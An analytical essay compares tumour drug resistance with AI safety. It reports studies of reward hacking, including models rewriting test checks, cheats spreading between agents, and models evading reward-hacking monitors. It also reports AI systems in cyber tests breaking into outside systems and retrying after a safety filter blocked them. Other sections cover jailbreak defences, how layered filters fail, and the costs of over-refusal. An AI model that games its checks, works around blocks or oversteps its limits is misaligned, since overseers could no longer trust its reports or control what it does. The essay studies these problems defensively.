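Standard treatment often uses the highest dose a patient can tolerate. This kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones with more space and nutrients. Seyedi and colleagues describe an alternative called adaptive therapy, which grew out of pest control, where farmers leave some areas unsprayed so that susceptible insects survive. The doctor aims to hold the tumour at a stable size. The surviving sensitive cells compete with the resistant ones, which often need more resources to maintain their resistance.

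By late 2024, one clinical trial of the idea had been completed, in metastatic prostate cancer. Patients stopped the drug when their tumour burden fell below half its starting level and resumed when it climbed back. Their time to progression on scans doubled. Arizona State University's *From food crops to cancer clinics* describes a study of resistant breast cancer in mice, in which adjusting or alternating the doses of two drugs prolonged survival and used less of the drugs overall. These results are promising but thin evidence for changing how doctors treat patients.

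The method works only if the two kinds of cell slow each other's growth. It would fail with Lewontin's bacteria in surplus broth, because leaving the slower strain alive does not slow the faster one. It also helps if resistant cells grow more slowly than others when the drug is absent. The mutant RNA doubled as fast as ordinary RNA once the chemical was gone, so a break from the chemical would not have made it rarer.

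A developer could stop a known but unpatched jailbreak at any time, much as a drug could kill a drug-sensitive cell. But unlike tumour cells, jailbreaks compete only for attackers' attention, because any number of them can work on the same model at once. Someone who already has a working jailbreak has less reason to look for another, so leaving one open might slow the search a little. It would not slow researchers and bounty hunters much, since they earn money or reputation by finding new ones.

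The larger objection is that the first jailbreak that works may give an attacker everything they wanted. By contrast, a tumour does more damage as it grows, so a patient may live for years with one that stays the same size. A developer who left a working jailbreak open to delay the discovery of five others would be giving attackers the output that the delay was meant to keep from them.

A fake opening avoids this problem. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* mentions a defence for open models that lets an attacker remove the refusals but then makes most answers to hazardous requests false. An attacker might spend a long time on it and get little in return. The defence works by deceiving a person, not by anything like competition between cells, and it fails once that person can check the answers.

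Pest managers also rotate their chemicals. According to Seyedi and colleagues, they try never to use the same type twice in a row, so that resistant insects can't multiply far before they meet a different one. A developer could rotate filters in the same way, and an attacker would have to find out which one was running. But rotation works best when resistance fades during the gaps, as it did in some of the colorectal cancer patients who responded to cetuximab again after a break. Attackers don't lose an old jailbreak during the gaps, because they can save it and try it again whenever the old filter returns.

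## Do models trained to complete tasks behave more like tumours?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights based on the scores. Behaviour that earns more reward becomes more common, as faster-growing cells do in a tumour. A chatbot with fixed weights is not under this selection, because a successful answer doesn't make similar answers more likely later.

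Models sometimes score well without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that such a model is often optimising its objective exactly as the designers specified it, in which case the mistake is in the specification.

### Shares that grow with their payoff

The replicator equation, from evolutionary game theory, describes how strategies compete:

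x′ = x × f / F.

Here x is a strategy's share in one round, x′ is its share in the next, f is its payoff, and F is the average payoff of all strategies, weighted by their shares in the current round. In a tumour, the strategies are cell types and the payoff is how fast each type multiplies. In a model under training, the strategies are ways of attempting a task and the payoff is the reward.

Suppose a model works honestly in 98% of its attempts, uses exploit A in 1% and uses exploit B in 1%. Honest work pays 0.6 on average, because the model sometimes fails. The developer has patched exploit A, so it pays 0, but exploit B pays 0.9. The average payoff is

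0.98 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.597.

After one round, exploit A has vanished, honest work has risen to 98.5% of attempts and exploit B to 1.5%, so the patch seems to have worked. But the ratio of exploit B to honest work grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 every round. Exploit B started 98 times rarer than honest work, and 1.5¹² is about 130, so it overtakes honest work after 12 rounds. After 20 rounds it makes up 97% of attempts.

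If the developer had left exploit A open and it had also earned a reward of 0.9, the two exploits together would have overtaken honest work after ten rounds, so the patch delayed the takeover by two rounds. With updates switched off, as in a deployed model, the shares stay at 98%, 1% and 1% however many attempts the model makes.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports real figures of this kind from an early training run. In one coding environment, models used leaked answers in 12.33% of all attempts, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. If all rewards were the same size, attempts that used a leak received about 3.5 times the average reward, and under the equation their share would rise from 12% to 43% in a single round. The developers removed the leaks.

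The equation idealises both systems. Tumour cells mutate and change state, and their growth rate depends on their neighbours. A model has one set of weights that produces every strategy, rather than a population, so an update that favours one strategy can alter the others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that certain learning rules follow the equation when each update is very small. But *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), which uses the equation, calls it an "idealized simplification" of standard updates. In the standard method, how strongly an update reinforces a strategy also depends on how common that strategy already is, so a rare exploit would initially spread much more slowly than in the example.

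In the equation, a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating likewise stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning when researchers filtered examples of it out of a model's earlier training data. A drug also cannot favour resistant cells until the tumour contains some.

There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning makes exploits more common outside training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports cheating rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, but treats the result as only suggestive because it is one comparison within one family of models.

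### What replaced a blocked exploit

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and gave them access to the program that checked their answers. From the first steps, the models often tried to rewrite the checks, but so badly that their code still failed. These attempts received little reward, much as if a developer had patched them, and after about ten steps the models began solving the problems honestly. By about step 25, a different way of rewriting the checks had appeared, which worked and soon dominated. The same sequence occurred in all five repeats with each model.

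Whether the models returned to cheating depended on how much reward they got from solving problems honestly. On easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, while the other, which solved fewer, did return. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could influence each update, both models went back to cheating sooner.

Developers can also penalise cheating directly. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on coding problems and deducted reward when a monitor detected cheating. One kind of monitor read the model's internal activity and another read its answers. With simple penalties, the model still ended up cheating in most runs, in ways the monitor was more likely to miss.

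An artificial monitor shows why. Wong and colleagues built one that was right 90% of the time and made its errors at random, so that the training had no pattern to exploit. They calculate that cheating then paid 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The figure for cheating follows if an undetected cheat earns 3.5 points and a detected one keeps only 0.5:

0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8.

By the same calculation, if honest attempts still earn a reward of 1.25, cheating earns more once the monitor catches fewer than three-quarters of cheats. Real monitors can fall below that rate during training because their errors have patterns. Monitors with random errors that were right only 70% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that had seemed equally or more accurate beforehand.

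In Cabanos and Hata's lung cancer experiment, some resistance was present before treatment and some arose during it. The monitor of internal activity failed in a similar order. The model first cheated in ways that the monitor had misclassified from the start. Training also shifted the model's internal activity in a way that made the monitor less accurate, but only after cheating had become common.

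### A hundred rounds of patches

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) test repeated patching most directly, in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes legislators or courts later addressed. A model proposed strategies and earned reward for good outcomes. Whenever it found a loophole, the researchers' program added a rule closing it, and any strategy that broke the new rule earned nothing.

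On the real regulations, the model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes during training. With fixed weights and the same kind of growing list of patches, it found 43%. This difference fits the idea that weight updates drive the search, but sampling many answers from the untrained model, with no patches, uncovered 54%. On 20 rule systems set in fictional worlds, such sampling uncovered 61% of the loopholes, compared with 52% for training. The model could therefore already find many of the loopholes before reinforcement learning began.

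Liu and colleagues also ran five of the systems for 100 rounds. The highest scores came early, but the number of loopholes kept rising to the end. Some later loopholes used the old mechanism, reworded to comply with the patch, so the count overstates how many separate routes the model found. Making penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but hardly reduced the total. Language models ran the simulations and judged the results, so the study is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it would happen in real institutions.

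A model can learn to exploit a reward meant to correct its behaviour. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training, returned to a version from before the habit appeared, and changed the tasks. Oncologists cannot do the same, because they cannot restore a tumour to an earlier population of cells.

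*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) suggests a structural reason why new forms of gaming tend to follow each fix. But some fixes hold. In *Maco-RL*, lenient grading had contributed to repeated collapses in reward, and after the developers tightened it, training stayed stable for the next 100 steps. Wong and colleagues trained another model to answer medical questions under a scoring rule that gave partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. With easier questions, a more sensitive threshold and a stronger judge, this agreement fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

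Continuing to look for problems may matter more than the developer's first fix. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested two responses to habits that a scoring model had rewarded by mistake. Retraining the scoring model on the habits already discovered did not prevent reward hacking, but penalties that the system kept discovering and updating during training reduced it.

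### Agents that copy a teammate

Cheating can also spread between agents whose weights never change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

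The cheating spread by imitation. All the agents in that comparison ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and no agent left more copies of itself by cheating. A closer match in a tumour is a paracrine signal, which changes the behaviour of neighbouring cells but not their genes. In networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

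The effect also depended on the text remaining in view. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. By contrast, a cell that inherits a resistance mutation stays resistant without continued signals from neighbouring cells.

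Some agents cheated without an example to copy. Vaid told 68 agents working alone only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated, apparently having worked out how from the task itself. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had almost always marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that an example gives an agent both a working method and a sign that the method is permitted. If so, an agent that sees a rejected cheat still learns the method, even though the rejection removes the sign of permission.

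The models differed greatly. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Selection among model outputs more closely resembles selection in a tumour when the system stores what succeeds. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents proving mathematical theorems. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques. After one agent found a way to get false proofs accepted, others copied the fraudulent entries, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. This was selection among texts, because the proofs varied, the grader determined which were saved, and later proofs copied earlier ones. The models did not change, and deleting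 the entries would have removed what they were copying.

The spread of cheating between agents is harder to measure in real incidents. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents shared exploits on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. They might have cheated without it. Vaid avoids this problem in experiments by choosing which agents see the cheat.

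### A single agent that keeps trying

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

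These models kept going by planning within one task. They tried one approach, saw the result and tried another, which neither imitation nor selection explains. Each worked alone, in runs of about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic faults them for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Stronger hints that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

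Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with a filter that blocks dangerous actions and tells the model why. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action with a simple change, which the filter also blocked. This is one of the clearest cases of a deployed model responding to a block by looking for another route, but Anthropic ran only a few of these replays. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, and an internal research model rarely continued its attack.

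Planning explains what happened during a task, but selection during training may explain why a model was so willing to persist. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The trained model attacked outside systems in simulations to steal an answer key, which it never did before this training. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how readily they cross such boundaries.

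The evidence on biased reasoning suggests the opposite. Anthropic found mild forms of it in roughly 2–4% of training attempts, and the rate did not rise during training. If reward had favoured biased reasoning, the rate should have risen.

People also did some of the selecting. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, but only one was trained on tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits. The company released the other because staff found it much more usable and its safety results seemed only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

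### Why a task goal differs from growth

A developer can reward a model for stopping, whereas a doctor can change which tumour cells divide fastest but can't make selection favour cells that stop dividing. Anthropic has built impossible training tasks where the model earns reward only by accepting that it can't complete them and leaving the obstacle alone. A version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of tasks about limits averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

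A task also has an end. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the set-up gave it no way to stop. If it had, the intrusion would probably have gone no further. By contrast, when one tumour cell stops dividing, the others carry on and may have more room.

Even a model trained heavily on reward may not develop an aim that outlasts the task. Qi, Wright and colleagues found that their model sought reward on the task in front of it but showed no sign of protecting itself or pursuing reward beyond that task. In tests without a clear grader or a rewarding way to misbehave, it appeared well behaved. Training may not even make a model seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand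 end of a game level and learned to run right whether or not the coin was there.

The difference could narrow. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a visible score or balance in new settings, at the expense of its assigned task. This habit persists beyond the tasks that taught it, although it still requires a score to pursue. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking models plausible should also expect models with related but broader aims. The closest counterpart to tumour growth would be a model that acted to pass its own traits on to later models. Such a model would have a reason to hide this aim from a developer trying to train it away.

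## Can a defence close many routes at once, and at what cost?

When a developer patches one jailbreak, attackers can move on to another. That would be harder if the developer blocked a point that every jailbreak has to pass, which may be the model's output. Jailbreaks can take countless forms, but each one succeeds only if the model outputs the forbidden answer, so checking the output could stop attacks that the developer has never seen. In a tumour, the equivalent point may be RAS or ERK, which carry signals from many receptors.

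A tumour can still overcome such a block, as some pancreatic cancers overcame daraxonrasib by gaining extra copies of the KRAS gene. Similarly, a language model's forbidden answer has to appear in its output, but it can be disguised, so an output check is only as effective as its ability to detect forbidden answers in any form.

### Looking for a known secret

An exact string of characters is about the easiest thing to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested this case in April 2026. Most of its researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems. They set up a chatbot whose standing instructions contained three secrets, including a database access code, and built a program to extract them. In each round, the program sent ten messages, kept the five that had revealed the most, rewrote them and added new approaches.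 The chatbot and the program both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off.

The team tested nine configurations against more than 20,000 attacks. Each reply received a leak score from 0 to 1. Revealing all three secrets was enough for a score of 0.9, which the team treated as critical.

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Input filter (fixed patterns plus a language model) | 39 |
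| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked above the user's text | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | 277 |
| These five defences together | None in 500 rounds |
| Output check | None in 500 rounds |
| The five defences plus the output check | None in 500 rounds |

The input filter failed sooner than any other defence, even though it ran outside the chatbot. It had to recognise every way of asking for the secrets, whereas the output check only had to search for text that the developer already knew. The five weaker defences did much better together than alone. When they ran together without the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.1, too low for even one complete secret.

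With the output check, the team reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although it describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. This shows that the check blocked exact copies, but a count of zero was almost guaranteed because the check and the program that scored the attacks looked for nearly the same thing. The check blocked any reply that contained strings from the standing instructions. The scoring program looked for the secrets, the chatbot's name, or at least seven consecutive words of the instructions. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret with spaces between the letters, the reply could have passed the check without being counted as a leak. The researchers acknowledge that both programs can miss reworded or encoded leaks.

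### Looking for dangerous knowledge

Suppose the secret is the code LARK-5520. The developer knows it before any attack, and harmless replies almost never contain it. The developer can also add the code spelled backwards or in common encodings to the list of forbidden strings. Better still, as the researchers recommend, the developer can keep the code out of the model's instructions, so the model cannot reveal it.

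A model can express knowledge of how to make a weapon in any language and in endless wordings, or spread it over several answers. Much of that knowledge also belongs in harmless answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Such knowledge is also harder to delete from a model than a line from its instructions. The filter has to judge what the text means and how dangerous it is, so developers usually train another model as the filter, and it blocks some harmless text and misses some dangerous text.

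### Filters trained on written rules

Anthropic's best-known attempt at such a filter starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model write requests and answers of both kinds. They created more examples by translating and rewording these and applying known jailbreak techniques, then trained one filter for inputs and another for outputs. The output filter scores the answer after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer before it is finished.

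The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

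In the most successful reports, participants mostly exploited the scoring. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced very long answers that gained points because of their length. One report that at first seemed to succeed on every question had benefited from a programming error, which released up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged the answer.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it. The team then built a more practical version, aimed only at chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. These figures made the method look usable, but they came from the second version, while it was the prototype that had withstood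 thousands of hours of human attack. Anthropic has since reported that participants in a bug bounty on its first-generation filters found one universal jailbreak.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in the output filter, which read the answer without the question. Attackers could have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only beside the question. Others scattered a harmful request among harmless material to get it past the input filter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that such disguises can make the model less useful. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Similarly, some drug-resistant tumour cells grow more slowly than other cells once treatment stops. But the gap between the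 32% and 49% scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that impair the model less.

The team replaced the input and output filters with one that reads each exchange, meaning the question together with the answer so far. This filter was more accurate but cost 50% more to run, so the team put a cheaper filter in front of it to decide which exchanges needed a closer look. Suppose the accurate filter costs 1 unit per exchange and the cheap one costs a third of a unit. If the cheap filter reads everything and passes on 10%, the average cost is

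1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43.

The final version replaces the lightweight filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. It passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, which reduces the average computation to about 0.055, one-eighth of the previous figure.

For each version, the team counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

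| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap filter, then accurate filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Costs are relative to the first row. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model. The saving is well established, but the gain in security is less certain. At the old system's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions, the bounties and the models behind the filters also changed between tests.

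Participants in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to jailbreak the final system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions. The previous version had passed the same test, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Filters of this kind also block jailbreaks only on the subjects their rules cover. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

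### Do the layers fail together?

Two filters can be far stronger than one if they miss different attacks. Suppose each lets through 1% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, the share that gets past both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

But if the second filter passes half of what the first one misses, the share is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

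1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1% with independent mistakes, and 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39% with overlapping ones.

With a single filter, the figure would be 63%. The second filter helps in either case, but most of its potential value depends on it making different mistakes from the first. Combinations of cancer drugs likewise lose most of their advantage when one mutation defeats both drugs.

Sharma and colleagues tested their prototype on a sample of prompts from the people who had attacked it. Against the model's refusal training alone, 14% of the prompts succeeded. This fell to 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters, so the output filter let through a quarter of the attacks that had got past the input filter. To tell whether the two filters tended to miss the same attacks, we would also need to know what share of all the attacks the output filter would have missed by itself.

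Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap more directly by comparing how different filters ranked the same set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe's rankings matched those of a separate language-model filter less closely than the rankings of two such filters matched each other. Combining the probe with one filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters, although all of them had been trained on similar examples. Adding a layer that works differently can therefore help more than adding one of the same kind, even if it uses much less compute.

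Putting filters one after another doesn't always multiply the protection. In the cost-saving arrangement, an exchange reaches the accurate filter only if the cheap one flags it. An attack succeeds if either of them misses it, so the misses add up:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 2%.

The developers therefore set the first stage to flag far more than it should. A false alarm there uses only some extra computing, whereas a miss can't be corrected later.

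False refusals add up too when any one of several filters can block a request. Five filters that each wrongly block 0.1% of harmless requests can together block up to 0.5%. In a small test reported in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), adding one detector to a set of prompt-injection filters raised the false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 3.8%. The test used 339 harmless prompts chosen because they contain suspicious-looking words.

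The same project shows that one filter can catch attacks that another misses. An attack designed to defeat one detector cut that detector's detection rate from 100% to zero, but the full set of filters still caught all 20 attacks. With one of the other filters switched off, the set caught 14. The test was tiny, though, and the attacker had targeted only one detector. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past stacked filters.

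An attacker who adapts also breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. A fixed filter usually treats the same text the same way, so repeating a blocked message achieves little, while a message that has passed once will probably pass again. The attacker also learns from earlier attempts. In the Swept AI tests, the defence with security rules at both ends of the instructions leaked something in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277 rounds. The leaks were trivial for most of that time, until a single round produced a critical one. A success rate measured early in such a search is therefore a poor predictor of the final outcome.

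Sometimes the arithmetic favours the defender. A complicated weapons project might need detailed answers to ten separate questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting each one, roughly the best that any participant managed against the prototype, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

Sharma and colleagues use a model of this kind to argue that even an imperfect filter could greatly reduce what an attacker can achieve. They call it illustrative because it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. A universal jailbreak would violate the independence assumption because the same method would get answers to all ten questions. Anthropic's bounties focus on finding universal jailbreaks for this reason.

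### Making attempts expensive

If enough attempts will eventually succeed, a developer can try to limit how many an attacker gets. The automated attack in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* found a universal jailbreak for Constitutional Classifiers in February 2026, using about 660,000 queries at a cost of about $330. AISI ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans, and notes that repeated flags would probably have got an ordinary account closed. It doubts that better filters alone can stop such attacks and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

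Munirathinam's software includes a simple monitor of this type. It lowers the blocking threshold for a source after ten messages from that source have each fallen just short of it. An attacker could spread the messages over many accounts, so the monitor would also need a way to link those accounts.

A developer can also charge for blocked requests. Anthropic does this for some requests that its filters block before any answer appears, partly "to disrupt coordinated attacks", according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. AISI's queries cost about a twentieth of a cent each. If the filter had blocked half of them and each block had cost one cent, the bill would have risen by $3,300, to about eleven times the original. Legitimate users also pay when the filter blocks them by mistake, so Anthropic charges only where it says false refusals are rarest, which includes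 biology but not cybersecurity. Bans also risk harming legitimate users, because a biologist whose harmless questions keep setting off the filter may look, in the records, much like someone testing its limits.

Rapid updates limit how long a jailbreak stays useful. Peng and colleagues showed that a developer can retrain a filter from a single example. Anthropic says it will begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. An automated attacker can repeat the search after each update, but each new search costs money and requires another large batch of suspicious queries.

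Hiding a safeguard makes it harder to test. Anthropic at first hid the Fable 5 filters that restrict help with building advanced language models. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false refusals. The company then made the filters visible and called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff", because people should know when a safeguard has affected their answer.

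Identity checks address a problem that training cannot solve. A professional hired to test a company's defences may send exactly the same request as a criminal attacking it, and the difference lies in who is asking and with whose permission. Anthropic therefore blocks such testing on Fable 5 until it can better restrict access to people it trusts. For biology, OpenAI offers trusted access to applicants who can verify their identity, organisation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. These checks let a developer keep strict filters for everyone else, but they protect less against a stolen account or a researcher with bad intentions. They also favour established institutions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for example, is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

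### Who bears the cost of a false refusal?

A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose a filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, as Anthropic's final system did, and 1% of requests come from people who work in biology. If all the refusals fell on them, the filter would refuse 5% of their requests and none from anyone else.

Anthropic went much further with Fable 5, releasing it with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a weaker model. It says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it refined the filter. In August 2026, after rewriting the rules and retraining the filter, it reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were going to the weaker model. Students and doctors gained most from the change. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 was still not usable for professional research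 or drug development.

The same filters also affected independent evaluators. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully test the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic keeps customers' data, partly to help it investigate jailbreaks.

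The nearest equivalent in cancer treatment is toxicity. Healthy cells also use RAS and ERK when they divide, so a drug that blocks a point shared by many routes can harm them. In the BEACON trial, adding a MEK inhibitor made severe side effects more common and did little to improve survival. When doctors raise a dose, they stop more tumour cells but harm more healthy ones. Similarly, when developers lower the level of suspicion at which a filter blocks a request, it stops more jailbreaks but also more harmless requests that resemble them.

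Better design can ease this trade-off. When Sharma and colleagues retrained their filters with improved methods under the prototype's original rules, refusals of ordinary traffic fell from 44% to 1.74%. Fewer of the sampled attacks succeeded too, though the new version had an advantage because people had written those attacks to defeat the prototype. Similarly, a drug that binds only the mutant form of a protein spares healthy cells without a lower dose.

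The two cases differ in who is harmed and who benefits. A cancer patient who suffers a drug's side effects may also benefit from it, and can weigh one against the other. When a filter blocks a toxicologist's question, the toxicologist goes without an answer, while the benefit goes to people who might have been victims of an attack. The toxicologist has no say in setting the filter's threshold, and the developer is affected only if users complain or leave.

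Toxicity also builds up in one body, which limits how much treatment a patient can take. False refusals are spread across many people, and most are easier to undo. The user can rephrase the question, accept the weaker model's answer or go to another company. That makes a strict filter more tolerable than a toxic drug, but an attacker whom the filter correctly refuses has the same options, which can weaken the protection.

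Developers can also make exceptions that doctors can't. They can give a verified researcher a less restricted model and keep the strict filter for others. Some cancer drugs come close by attaching to a protein that is more common on tumour cells, as trastuzumab deruxtecan does with HER2, but doctors have no way to exempt healthy cells that carry the same protein.
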